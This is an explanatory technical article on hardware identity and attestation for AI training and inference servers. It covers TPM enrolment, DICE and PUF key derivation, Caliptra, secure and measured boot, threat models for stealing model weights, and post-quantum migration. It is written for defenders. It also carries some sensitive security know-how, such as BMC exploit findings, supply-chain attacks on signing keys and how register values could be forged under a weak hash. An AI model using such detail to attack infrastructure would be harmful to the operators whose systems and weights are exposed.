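# Hardware identity and attestation for AI training and inference machines

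## Why an AI provider needs to know its machines, and the basic parts

Hardware identity and attestation let a computer check over a network which physical machine it is connected to and what software that machine has started. The identity comes from a secret key inside a chip. Attestation adds a statement about the machine's firmware and software, signed with such a key, which another computer can check before it sends anything sensitive. Engineers have had these tools for ordinary processors for many years. AI providers, the companies that train models and serve them to users, want these tools mostly to protect model weights.

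Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what a model has learned. A model has billions of them, and the largest models have trillions. They are stored in ordinary files, so someone who copies the files has the model without having paid to train it, and can run it with none of the developer's safeguards. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, makes the point about safeguards in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. He was talking about weights that companies publish on purpose, but the same is true of stolen weights.

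### Why encryption alone does not protect weights

OpenAI wrote in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) that model weights are hard to guard because they are useful almost only online. A machine that answers users' requests must have the weights loaded and be reachable from the internet, and researchers need the weights on research clusters to develop the next model. Other valuable digital secrets can stay offline. The authorities that issue the web's root certificates can keep their master keys permanently disconnected, split a key so that several people must combine their parts to use it, and guard the hardware. Cryptocurrency owners can do something similar with "cold wallets".

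Encrypting a model's weights on disk and in transit protects them only until they are used. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, explains that a processor answers a request by multiplying the user's input by the weights, and that it needs the unencrypted values to do this. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting it, is not yet practical at this scale. The machine must therefore hold the unencrypted weights at some point, and on an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read them.

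In response, OpenAI proposed six security measures, listing "trusted computing for AI accelerators" first. Accelerators are the chips, chiefly GPUs, that do a model's arithmetic. OpenAI wanted GPUs to prove cryptographically that they are genuine and unmodified. It also wanted weights to stay encrypted until they reach the GPU, so that a compromised host or storage system would yield only encrypted data. Each GPU would have a unique cryptographic identity, so a company could encrypt weights for only a specific GPU or group of GPUs.

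OpenAI called the technology nascent, noted that the equivalents on ordinary processors had suffered from vulnerabilities, and said success was "far from given". France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, also holds that confidential computing, the general name for protecting data while a machine works on it, is not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system. OpenAI has also designed its own accelerator, Jalapeño, with Broadcom and plans to first deploy it by the end of 2026, so it is now responsible for some of what it asked chip makers to do in 2024.

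Before a provider lets a machine decrypt weights, it needs to know which machine this is, what it is running, and who physically controls it. A good answer to one of these questions tells the provider little about the others. A server that the provider bought and registered last year can start up with firmware that an intruder altered last night, and an unregistered server can run exactly the approved software. Even a registered server running approved software can be in a room where someone has wired a probe to its memory. The provider can use keys in chips to check identity and signed records of start-up to check software. Physical control is harder to check remotely, because the provider receives only what the chips report, and a chip has no direct way to report who is in the room.

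### What is inside one AI server

NVIDIA's DGX B300, a current AI machine, is a single box that weighs 168 kg in its standard version and draws about 14.5 kW. It is a collection of smaller computers, and nearly every part runs firmware, the low-level software that controls a particular piece of hardware.

| Part | What it does | Its own firmware |
|---|---|---|
| 2 host CPUs | Run the operating system and the software that serves the model | Yes, the system BIOS |
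| BMC (baseboard management controller) | Lets administrators control the server remotely | Yes |
| TPM (trusted platform module) | Holds keys and records what started | Yes |
| 8 GPUs, 288 GB of memory each | Hold the weights in use and do the arithmetic | Yes |
| 2 NVSwitch chips | Form the fabric that joins the GPUs | Yes |
| 8 ConnectX-8 network cards | Connect the GPUs to other servers | Yes |
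| 2 BlueField-3 cards | Connect to the storage and management networks | Yes |

The fabric matters because large models do not fit on one GPU. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1 TB, more than three times what one of these GPUs can hold. A provider therefore has to vouch for all the GPUs that share the model and for the links between them. Other designs divide the hardware differently. For example, NVIDIA's *Node Configurations* describes a four-GPU tray for the company's rack-sized GB300 systems and lists a TPM among the tray's requirements.

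Less obvious components also have firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* has 21 entries with their own version numbers, including the power supplies, the drives, and several small programmable chips on the boards. Any of this firmware could in principle contain malicious code that reinstalling the operating system would not remove. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US standards agency NIST, describes LoJax, malware discovered in 2018 that infected the start-up firmware of ordinary computers, survived reinstallation and was not detected by standard virus scans.

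The BMC deserves particular suspicion because it has its own network port, gives an administrator a remote keyboard and screen, and can attach remote storage. It is also the only part of the machine available when fewer than three of the twelve power supplies are running. NVIDIA's offensive security researchers reverse-engineered a BMC firmware package common in modern data centres, found 18 vulnerabilities, and built nine working exploits. Vulners' *CVE-2025-23337* records a flaw in several NVIDIA systems, including the B300 generation, that could let someone with administrator rights on the BMC gain the same rights on the separate controller that manages the GPU board. A check that covers only the host's operating system would miss these BMC flaws.

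### Hashes, signatures and protected hardware

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a mathematical function computes from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A measurement is a hash of firmware, software or configuration, recorded in protected hardware.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the owner signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true.

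The checker still needs to know whose public key it has. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given party, and a certificate chain links several of these, each vouching for the next, back to an authority the checker already accepts. On NVIDIA's systems, each part that attests has a private key that signs its measurements, and NVIDIA supplies a chain for each such key that ends at its own certificate authority. (How the private key gets into the chip in the first place is the subject of the next section.)

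A root of trust is a component, usually in silicon, that the rest of the system has to rely on because nothing beneath it can check that it behaves correctly. Designers try to keep it small. Bartock and colleagues note that a root of trust fixed in hardware is hard for an attacker to change, but the manufacturer may be unable to patch it either. NVIDIA's firmware list for the B300 has separate entries for the "external root of trust" of the BMC and of the BIOS, so these components are not entirely fixed in hardware and run some updatable code.

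An HSM (hardware security module) is a hardened device that stores keys and uses them on request without revealing them. A TPM (trusted platform module) is a similar, smaller component inside the server, implemented as a chip or in firmware. It stores keys, records the measurements that the start-up code sends it, and signs that record. It does not inspect anything itself, so the record's accuracy depends on the start-up code.

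A TEE (trusted execution environment) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the rest of the machine, including its operating system, should not be able to read. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the industry body the Confidential Computing Consortium, requires some assurance that outsiders cannot view or alter the data inside, or alter the code. People confuse TEEs with TPMs, but the two differ greatly in how they protect model weights. A TPM can show that a server started approved software, but an intruder who later takes over that software can still read the weights from memory. A TEE is meant to keep the weights unreadable even after such a takeover.

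### Attester, verifier and relying party

Attestation involves more than one computer, and most of the field takes its vocabulary from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9334. People often call it a standard, but its formal status is informational. It defines roles and terms and leaves data formats to others.

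The attester is the machine being checked. It produces evidence about itself, which for a server is a signed attestation report. The verifier checks the signature, compares the measurements with reference values (known-good measurements that typically come from a manufacturer), and issues a result. The relying party acts on that result. In one of the document's use cases, which is close to the AI provider's, a protected environment in a device attests to a manufacturer's service, which then releases a machine-learning model or the key to decrypt one. In an AI company, the attester would be an inference server, and the relying party would be a key management service (KMS), which holds the decryption key for the weights.

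The verifier and the relying party apply separate policies. A verifier may confirm that a server is genuine and fully patched, and the KMS may still refuse it because this model is not supposed to run in that region. The verifier's result can reach the relying party in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester collects the result from the verifier and presents it to relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. One organisation can play several roles at once.

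Attestation is more complicated for an AI server because it contains many attesters. The document's term for this is a composite device. A lead attester gathers evidence from the others and passes it on, and the verifier has to appraise every part before it can judge the whole device.

A fourth role, the endorser, vouches that a device can produce trustworthy evidence. The endorser is usually the manufacturer, and a verifier that accepts its endorsement accepts every device of that make, including one in an attacker's physical possession. Birkholz and colleagues note that possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, and that owners may therefore want to run an endorser that vouches only for their own machines.

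### Who might attack

The simplest adversary is an outside intruder who has gained root access, meaning full administrative control of the operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic tell designers to assume that this attacker controls every machine and network resource outside the TEE, including the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The remaining target is the code inside the TEE. A bug in how that code parses incoming data could let the intruder run commands where the decrypted weights are held, and the measurements taken at start-up would still match their expected values.

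A cloud administrator legitimately has the access that the intruder had to steal. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), part of a draft framework for attestation in the cloud, assumes this adversary fully controls the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), the network and the disks. OpenAI wanted to protect weights from unauthorised cloud engineers and data-centre technicians, and from outsiders who exploit or corrupt those staff. MITRE's adversaries also include another customer on the same physical machine, who tries to infer secrets from shared hardware, and an insider at the AI company who has valid credentials and deploys altered software.

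Threat models differ on whether they cover a technician with physical access. The Confidential Computing Consortium puts basic physical attacks in scope, such as extracting memory modules, monitoring the bus between chips or plugging a device into a port, and excludes only long or invasive work such as scraping down a chip. MITRE excludes all physical attacks because it considers them the cloud provider's responsibility. That is reasonable for a customer who trusts the provider's guards and staff, but it omits the very attacks that worry an AI company that counts the provider's technicians among its adversaries.

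A supply-chain attacker tampers with a machine before it reaches its owner, for example by swapping hardware or firmware during shipping or planting code at the vendor. The Consortium expects its technology to resist crude changes like an added debugging port, but excludes attacks at the chip factory or while a key is being put into the chip. This exclusion is hard to avoid because an attacker who copied a chip's private key at the factory could sign reports that look genuine to any verifier.

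States can do all of these things at once, and with patience. RAND (2024), the US research organisation, catalogued 38 ways to attack model weights and estimated the odds for five classes of attacker. It estimated that the chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in the software that runs a model was below 20% for an amateur and above 80% for the most capable states. The Consortium aims only to make attacks not "economically or logically viable", and it concedes that states may weigh the costs differently. *No one is safe* (ProtoThema, 2026) summarises security assessments, cited by the Financial Times, that place OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on RAND's five-level scale. This rating suggests that they can withstand conventional attacks but remain open to espionage by advanced states.

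A state can also use the law to coerce a verification service. MITRE's list includes a service, run by a cloud provider or chip maker, that someone has compromised or coerced into passing the wrong machine. MITRE proposes that the relying party accept only evidence rooted in the silicon itself, not an outside service's results, but the relying party must still trust the company that made the chip.

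## Giving each machine an identity that cannot be copied

Every server arrives with a serial number on the chassis, usually the same number in the firmware, and a hardware address for each network port. Staff need these labels to find machines, but the labels don't prove a machine's identity, because anyone who has read one can copy it. An administrator can change a port's address with one command. An intruder who has seen a serial number on an invoice or in a log can program it into a different server.

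A private key is better because a chip can prove that it holds the key without revealing it. The checker sends a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce. The chip signs the nonce, and the checker tests the signature against the public key it has on file. Someone who records the exchange can't reuse the signature, because the next nonce will be different. The key must stay in the chip for this to work, so chip makers create it inside the silicon or load it at the factory, and provide no command that outputs it. Copying the identity then requires an attack on the chip or the factory.

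### Enrolling a TPM

A TPM leaves the factory with a secret random seed, from which it derives its endorsement key (EK). The manufacturer signs a certificate for the public half of the EK. Struk (2020) pointed out in *Device Identity Attestation with tpm2-tools* that the same parameters always give the same EK, even after someone has cleared the TPM and wiped the disk. The exception is a rarely used command that replaces the seed, after which the manufacturer's certificate no longer matches the EK.

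The EK normally only decrypts, and the TPM creates a separate attestation key (AK) to sign reports. The keys were separated for privacy, because an EK identifies one machine for life and a laptop that used it everywhere would be easy to track. A tutorial from tpm2-software (2020), a project for open-source TPM tools, describes the option of using a different AK for each party that checks the machine. A provider checking its own servers does not need this privacy, but it can still replace an AK at any time without changing the EK.

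At this point nobody has certified the AK. EK certificates are public, so an intruder could send a real one along with an AK made in ordinary software. The provider's certificate authority (CA) has to confirm that both keys are in one TPM. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), the industry body that writes the TPM standard, outlines the usual exchange in *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025). In more detail, it works like this:

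1. The server sends the CA its EK certificate and the public half of the new AK.
2. The CA checks that the certificate leads back to a TPM maker it accepts. It then picks a random secret and encrypts it so that opening it takes both the EK and the AK's "name", a hash of the AK's public key and attributes.
3. The server passes this package to its TPM with the command TPM2_ActivateCredential. The TPM releases the secret only if it also holds the key with exactly that name.
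4. The server returns the secret, and the CA issues a certificate for the AK.

This process is called credential activation. The CA must also check that the AK's attributes mark it as "restricted", which means it signs only statements that the TPM itself produced. Without that limit, an intruder's software could write a false report and have a genuine TPM sign it.

Credential activation gives the CA no information about the TPM's firmware, which may have known flaws. The 2025 guidance from the Trusted Computing Group describes a variant that provides this information with no extra network traffic. The CA encrypts a one-time signing key to the EK. The TPM imports that key and uses it to certify the AK, and the resulting statement includes the TPM's firmware version.

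The procedure depends on the manufacturer's certificate. BlindLlama is a system for serving AI models privately. Its documentation, *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)*, describes a server that recorded hashes of its code and model weights in a cloud TPM, and warns that Microsoft's Azure did not provide a signed endorsement for the TPM's attestation key. So users could check that some key had signed the report, but not that the key belonged to a real TPM.

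Even a perfect EK certificate identifies only the TPM, not the server that contains it. According to the same TCG guidance, a server's manufacturer can tie the TPM to a particular machine with another document, the platform certificate. Some manufacturers also install a permanent identity at the factory, called the IDevID (initial device identifier). STMicroelectronics, for example, sells a TPM with two key pairs that its own CA has already certified, one for identity and one for attestation. Owners can also add their own identity, which is useful, according to SPIRL's *TPM Device Identity*, because they can rotate and revoke it without involving the TPM maker.

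### Deriving the key from the firmware

GPUs, drives and network cards often have no TPM. Many use DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), another TCG standard, which needs little more than a secret in fuses and some start-up code that nobody can change. Fuses are tiny one-time switches that the factory sets permanently. The secret they hold is the unique device secret (UDS). When the device powers on, it hashes the first piece of changeable code, H(code), and computes roughly

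CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(code))

An HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key as input, so nobody without the key can compute the result. The device derives a key pair from the output, called the compound device identifier (CDI), and then hides the unique device secret (UDS) until the next reset. Unchanged code gives the same CDI and keys at every start, while changing a single byte gives unrelated ones. An intruder who replaces the firmware therefore cannot sign as the old firmware, even with full control of everything that runs afterwards.

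Each later stage repeats the step, using the previous stage's CDI in place of the UDS. Before handing over control, each stage also signs a certificate for the next stage's key that includes that stage's measurement. A legitimate update changes the keys too, but the verifier can follow the new certificates back to one that has not changed.

This design also allows recovery from the theft of some secrets. Suppose version 7 of a device's firmware has a bug that lets an attacker read its CDI. The attacker can then permanently impersonate version 7 on that device. But the provider can install version 8 and stop accepting version 7, because version 8's key comes from the previous stage's secret, which the attacker never had.

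Stealing the UDS itself is much worse, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification treats it as a realistic supply-chain attack. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip makers build into larger chips such as CPUs and GPUs. Under the specification, the vendor can never renew a device's factory identity, whose certificate expires at the end of the year 9999. To reduce reliance on the factory identity, an owner can program two 16-byte slots of fuses with new random values. The device mixes these with the UDS to produce a local identity, the LDevID. Someone who copied the UDS before delivery cannot derive the LDevID key.

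The owner still has to register the right LDevID. An attacker with the UDS can sign a false one that looks genuine, so CHIPS Alliance tells owners not to rely on the factory identity alone when registering an LDevID. It is sensible to register it over a direct connection to a machine that staff can see. Caliptra also has no general service for revoking LDevIDs, so owners should keep a list of the ones they accept.

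### Regenerating a key from manufacturing variation

Fuses keep their contents while the power is off, so a laboratory with enough time can try to read them under a microscope. A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing the key. A common kind uses SRAM, the memory inside a processor. Each SRAM cell settles at 0 or 1 when it powers up, and small manufacturing variations determine which value most cells usually take. The pattern varies randomly from chip to chip but is nearly the same each time a given chip powers up.

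Readings of the same chip vary slightly, but a key with even one wrong bit is useless. Suppose a design uses 3,840 cells. Two readings of the same chip might differ in 6% of them, or about 230 bits, while readings of two different chips would differ in about half, or 1,920 bits. This gap is wide enough for error correction to recover the same key only on the right chip.

In a small example with five cells, the cells read 10110 at the factory. The chip picks a random key bit, say 1, writes it five times as 11111, and stores 01001, which has a 1 wherever the two strings differ. This string, called helper data, need not be secret. Months later one cell flips and the cells read 10010. The chip flips the positions marked in the helper data and gets 11011. The majority of those bits is 1, so the chip recovers its key bit.

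With 15 cells per key bit, the 3,840 cells yield a 256-bit key. A key bit is wrong only if at least eight of its 15 cells flip. At a 6% error rate, and if cells flip independently, this happens about seven times in ten million. The key would then fail about once in 5,300 starts, which is too often for a large fleet, so real products use stronger codes. These products must also correct for cells that produce 1 more often than 0, because the helper data otherwise reveals part of the key.

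Despite its name, a physically unclonable function (PUF) is not always impossible to clone. In 2013 Helfmeier and colleagues cloned an SRAM PUF by altering a second chip with a focused ion beam. A PUF also protects the key only while the chip is off, because the key is held in ordinary circuits once the chip has regenerated it. A chip maker can use a PUF instead of fuses as the source of a DICE secret, but still needs the rest of the design.

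### Who signs for the silicon

| Root of trust | Where it is | Who certifies its identity |
|---|---|---|
| TPM | Separate chip, or firmware | TPM maker, then the owner |
| Caliptra | Block inside a CPU, GPU or other chip | Chip vendor, optionally the owner |
| OpenTitan | Open-source design for a separate chip or a block in a larger one | Company that has the chip made, then the owner |
| Google Titan | Google's own chip in its servers | Google |
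| AWS Nitro | Amazon's own cards and security chip in its servers | Amazon |
| NVIDIA device identity key | Fuses in the GPU | NVIDIA |

Google and Amazon make and certify their own roots of trust and operate the servers that contain them. Customers therefore have to trust fewer suppliers, but an AI company renting these servers has no separate party to confirm what Google or Amazon certifies. With Caliptra, both the vendor and the owner can certify the chip's keys, and CHIPS Alliance requires both to sign Caliptra's own firmware.

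NVIDIA's arrangement is closed, but Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed much of it for the H100 GPU in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). Each GPU's fuses hold a unique device identity key that only one security processor inside the GPU can use. As in DICE, the GPU derives its attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and the identity key certifies it. The chain has three more certificates above those for these two keys: one for the authority that provisions devices, one for the GPU model, and NVIDIA's root. Such layers let a company keep its root key offline and use a lower-level key on the production line.

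That production-line key is an attractive target because a thief could use it to certify any number of fake devices. In Caliptra's design, the vendor keeps it in a hardware security module (HSM) connected to the factory's equipment. Thales, which sells HSMs, proposes hardware certified to level 3 of the US standard FIPS 140-3 for Caliptra's signing keys. In 2017, Google described a slower procedure for Titan, in which an offline authority certifies a chip only after several administrators approve.

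A hardware security module (HSM) protects a signing key from theft but can still sign a fraudulent request. CHIPS Alliance describes an attacker between the new chip and the HSM who replaces the chip's certificate request with one for the attacker's own key. The HSM would sign it, giving the attacker a genuine certificate for a fake device. Caliptra 1.0 alone did not fully address this attack. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of the request, though vendors must still secure the rest of the production line.

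Access to an HSM may also help someone work out the key. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports an attack from the University of California San Diego and Inria on devices that apply an RSA key to any number a caller sends, without padding. After billions of such queries, breaking a 2,048-bit key takes about 2^90 operations instead of 2^112. The researchers tested the attack on Thales HSMs. The attack does not apply directly to a standard endorsement key, because the TPM decrypts only padded challenges. Operators of signing authorities should disable unpadded RSA and limit how many requests each user can make.

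### One server from delivery to disposal

Suppose a provider buys a server with a TPM and eight NVIDIA GPUs. The supplier sends a list of EK public keys separately from the shipment. Technicians connect the server to an isolated network, where an enrolment service finds the server's EK on the list, runs credential activation and issues an AK certificate valid for 30 days.

The service then requests each GPU's certificates and a report signed over a new nonce. It checks the chain against its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with NVIDIA's status service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. A GPU on an attacker's premises would pass all these checks, so the service stores the eight GPU identities next to the server's EK, and the KMS can refuse any other combination. A fuller record would include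 the BMC and network cards.

A year later one GPU fails. The provider suspends the server, a technician swaps the GPU, and the service checks the new one and replaces one entry in the record. Replacing an entry should require a repair ticket and a second person's approval, or an intruder could register any genuine GPU as a spare part. If the technician replaces the whole board, which holds all eight GPUs, the service replaces all eight entries.

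Deleting the old GPU's entry revokes the GPU for this provider only. NVIDIA's status service still lists its certificate as valid, which is correct because nobody has stolen the key and NVIDIA may repair the GPU for someone else. If the provider suspected that someone had stolen the key, it would ask NVIDIA to revoke the certificate so that everyone rejects it.

If the key management service (KMS) checks only the attestation key certificate and not whether it has been revoked, a server that the provider removes on the first day of a 30-day certificate can keep getting keys for another 29 days. The KMS should check the server's record on every request, or the certificates should last hours instead of weeks.

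Before unplugging the server for disposal, the provider revokes the AK certificate and deletes the record. If the server were unplugged first, a thief could steal it in transit while the KMS still accepted it. Staff then erase the drives and clear the TPM. Clearing deletes the owner's keys but leaves the EK, so a buyer can enrol the same TPM again. Values burned into Caliptra's fuses also remain, so the device is still usable but may have no empty slots for its next owner.

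### When the signature scheme ages

Replacing a cryptographic algorithm is much harder than replacing a key, which is routine, because the code that checks the first signature at start-up is part of the chip. Infineon's *Future-proof security solution* commits the company to keeping a TPM model launched in 2022 available for at least ten years, and a server built with one near the end of that period could run well into the 2030s.

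Most of today's identities use RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC), and a large enough quantum computer would break both. Its owner could calculate a manufacturer's private signing key from the public one and certify fake TPMs or GPUs. Endorsement keys (EKs) are also used for decryption, so an attacker can record a secret encrypted to an EK today and decrypt it once such a computer exists.

The replacements are recent. Version 1.85 of the TPM 2.0 specification, which the TCG announced in *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026), adds ML-KEM for endorsement keys and ML-DSA for attestation keys. Both are US standards for post-quantum cryptography (PQC) built on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In August, *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) defined a "PQC-ready" TPM as one that meets the TCG's new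 profile for PCs, and an "upgradable" TPM as one that can reach that level through a quantum-safe update. The TCG was still preparing its certification programme at that time. wolfSSL's *Full Release Overview* describes a firmware TPM that already has the new commands, while Infineon has announced them for its next generation of chips. Infineon's 2022 model uses a post-quantum scheme only to protect its own firmware updates. An upgradable TPM will have left the factory before it gets its new endorsement key, so a buyer should ask who will certify that key.

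Caliptra is further along. Version 1 can check firmware with LMS, a signature scheme whose security depends only on a hash function. Version 2 adds ML-DSA, and CHIPS Alliance specifies both an ECC and an ML-DSA signature on each identity certificate. If keys are stolen, the vendor can use fuses to revoke up to four ECC keys, 32 LMS keys and four ML-DSA keys. The fuses cannot add a signature scheme that the start-up code lacks.

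In 2026, AI systems found several weaknesses that bear on these choices. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. No products in use relied on HAWK, but a chip maker that had adopted it early would have been unable to change the verification code built into its chips. In September, an engineer at the AI company Cognition used AI coding agents to factor RSA-260, an 862-bit number, for about $414,000 of computing. The method was already known, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), and the 2,048-bit keys common in TPMs are still far too large for it to factor.

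Anthropic's results of November 30 matter more, because they concern the replacements. An unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. At the sizes in use, it is slower than known attacks. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) reports that a review panel of 21 cryptographers estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions. The algorithm gains its advantage as the blocks of a lattice grow, but the two standards add blocks without enlarging them. The panel nevertheless expects improvements soon. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind both standards use.

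The panel advised organisations to continue the transition, choose the highest security levels and combine schemes with different mathematics. Caliptra follows this advice by using double signatures and the strongest version of ML-DSA. The benefit of double signatures disappears if a verifier accepts either signature alone, because an attacker then needs to break only the weaker scheme.

A hash-based scheme looks like the safer choice for checking firmware, since lattice attacks do not affect it. Caliptra supports LMS for this, and OpenTitan can use SLH-DSA, another hash-based standard. But LMS is a poor fit for signing attestation reports. Each LMS key contains a limited supply of one-time keys, and using one twice can let an attacker forge signatures. A vendor signing a few firmware releases can track the used keys in an HSM, but a GPU would need a counter that never returns to an earlier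 value after a power cut. SLH-DSA needs no counter, but its signatures are large and slow to produce.

On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI said they had found weaknesses in cryptographic protocols that posed no immediate threat to the public, and were consulting the US government on what to disclose and when, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Three days earlier the US National Security Agency had urged faster migration to quantum-resistant algorithms for national security systems, and warned that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be hard to update. New purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the agency's other instructions, which include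 planning to replace hardware where necessary. AI companies without national security contracts don't have to meet the deadline, but a GPU whose start-up code supports only elliptic-curve signatures will have the same limitation in their data centres.

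## Starting a machine only with approved firmware and software

A key in a chip identifies the server that has connected, but not the software it is running. Providers control that software with secure boot and record it with measured boot. In secure boot, each stage of start-up runs the next only if that stage has an approved signature, so secure boot can stop a server from starting. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next and sends the hash to the TPM before running it. This doesn't block any software by itself, but another computer can use the record to decide whether the server gets any keys.

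### From power-on to the model server

Many servers have a root-of-trust chip that holds the BMC and the CPUs in reset while it checks the signatures on their firmware. The BMC starts first, because administrators need it while the rest of the server is off. It runs its own small operating system and checks the signature on any new firmware that an administrator uploads.

The CPUs start next. On Intel servers with Boot Guard, the first code to run is an Intel-signed module. This module checks the first part of the main firmware against a hash signed by the server's manufacturer, according to TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, a guide to widely used open-source firmware code.

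The main firmware, which follows a standard called UEFI, prepares memory and devices, runs drivers stored on add-on cards, and loads a boot loader, the program that starts the operating system. UEFI Secure Boot checks these drivers and the boot loader against two lists: db, which holds approved certificates and hashes, and dbx, which holds forbidden ones. Most manufacturers put Microsoft's certificates in db, according to ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026), so Microsoft in effect decides what can start on most machines.

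Linux servers usually load a small Microsoft-signed boot loader called shim. Shim contains the Linux distributor's own certificate and uses it to check a larger boot loader, GRUB. GRUB then checks the kernel, the core of the operating system. This lets the distributor release new kernels without asking Microsoft to sign each one.

UEFI Secure Boot does not cover the software that serves or trains a model, so the provider has to extend the chain of checks to that software. For example, the provider can build a read-only disk image and put a hash of the whole image into the signed kernel package. The kernel then checks each block of the disk when reading it.

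Measured boot follows the same path and records hashes in the TPM's platform configuration registers (PCRs). A typical TPM has 24 registers. The firmware uses 0 to 7 and the operating system uses 8 to 15.

| Stage | What measured boot records | Register |
|---|---|---|
| Root-of-trust chip | Its own firmware, in its own signed report | Usually none |
| BMC | Its firmware, if the manufacturer wrote code for this | 0 or 2 |
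| CPU boot code | Boot Guard's module and manifests, and the first firmware code | 0 |
| UEFI firmware | Firmware code | 0 |
| | Settings, including boot order | 1 |
| | Drivers on add-on cards | 2 |
| | Secure Boot keys and lists | 7 |
| Boot loader | Shim and GRUB | 4 |
| Kernel | The kernel and its start-up options | 8 and 9 with GRUB |
| Serving or training image | Whatever the operator chooses | 8 to 15 |

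The BMC is the weak entry in this table because the TPM's record may not include it. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) treats the BMC as a separate platform from the host, and TianoCore leaves the code for recording BMC firmware to each manufacturer. A buyer should therefore ask whether a server's TPM record covers the BMC.

Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* gives an example of the last row. The company's AICert tool starts a training machine from a fixed, public image. It hashes the base model and the training inputs into register 14, and after training it hashes the new weights into register 8. AICert compares the registers for the software stack with known values, but users have to check the hashes of the inputs and weights themselves.

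A fleet needs both mechanisms. Secure boot works without a network and blocks altered firmware before it can damage hardware or attack other machines. But it accepts every unrevoked version that an approved party ever signed, and the provider can't tell from outside whether an intruder has switched secure boot off. Measured boot identifies the exact version, and register 7 shows whether UEFI Secure Boot was on and which keys it used.

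Because the TPM records whatever hashes it receives, the Trusted Computing Group requires that only the manufacturer can change the first code that takes measurements. Boot Guard's signature check is one way to enforce this.

### How the registers work

Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only ask the TPM to "extend" the register with a new measurement:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

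H is a hash function, and || means joining two strings end to end. Registers 0 to 15 return to their starting values only when the TPM resets, and the Trusted Computing Group forbids resetting the TPM without also resetting the host.

A toy hash shows the effect. It joins two two-digit numbers into one four-digit number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder. Suppose an intruder has altered the boot loader, so its measurement is 18 instead of 17.

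| Step | Approved start-up | Altered boot loader |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | 00 | 00 |
| Firmware (41) | 0041 → 41 | 0041 → 41 |
| Boot loader (17 or 18) | 4117 → 43 | 4118 → 44 |
| Kernel (63) | 4363 → 95 | 4463 → 01 |

The final values differ even though the kernel is the same. The altered boot loader couldn't prevent this because the firmware measured the loader before running it.

The intruder's software can still extend the register further, and with the toy hash it could restore the approved value, 95. Extending with 92 turns 01 into 0192, which leaves a remainder of 95. The intruder can find 92 by trying every possibility, since there are only 97 remainders. SHA-256, a hash function that TPMs commonly use, has 2^256 possible results. Finding a measurement that restores the approved value would take about that many attempts, more than any computer could make.

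Real firmware spreads these measurements over several registers, which all work the same way. Measuring the same components in a different order gives a different value.

A final value of 01 shows that something changed, but not what. The firmware therefore also keeps an event log, which lists every measurement in order. A verifier repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the register value the TPM has signed. If the intruder edits the log to show 17 instead of 18, the calculation gives 95, which doesn't match the signed value of 01. *TPM Event Log*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that this is why the log needs no protection of its own. According to Intel's *TPM Event Logs*, Linux can keep a separate log of files it measures after start-up, which a verifier checks in the same way.

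### Sealing a disk key

A TPM can also use its register values locally. The provider encrypts a server's disk and "seals" the disk key so that the TPM will decrypt the key only while chosen registers hold chosen values. A thief who takes only the drive can't decrypt the key without the TPM. If someone starts the server from a USB stick, the different boot loader changes the value in register 4, and the key stays sealed.

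Once the TPM has released the key, the key is in ordinary memory and sealing no longer protects it. The provider can at least stop later software from getting the key from the TPM again. The Trusted Computing Group describes firmware that seals a secret to the value a register holds early in start-up. The firmware extends the register before handing control to the operating system, so the TPM will not release the secret again until the next restart. Linux software can do the same with a disk key.

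### When an update locks out healthy machines

If a provider installs a new version of the UEFI firmware on 2,000 servers in one night, register 0 changes on all of them. Their disk keys stay sealed, and the KMS does not release the key to the weights. The KMS can't distinguish new official firmware from malicious firmware, because both produce a hash that isn't on its list.

The provider can avoid this by doing things in the right order:

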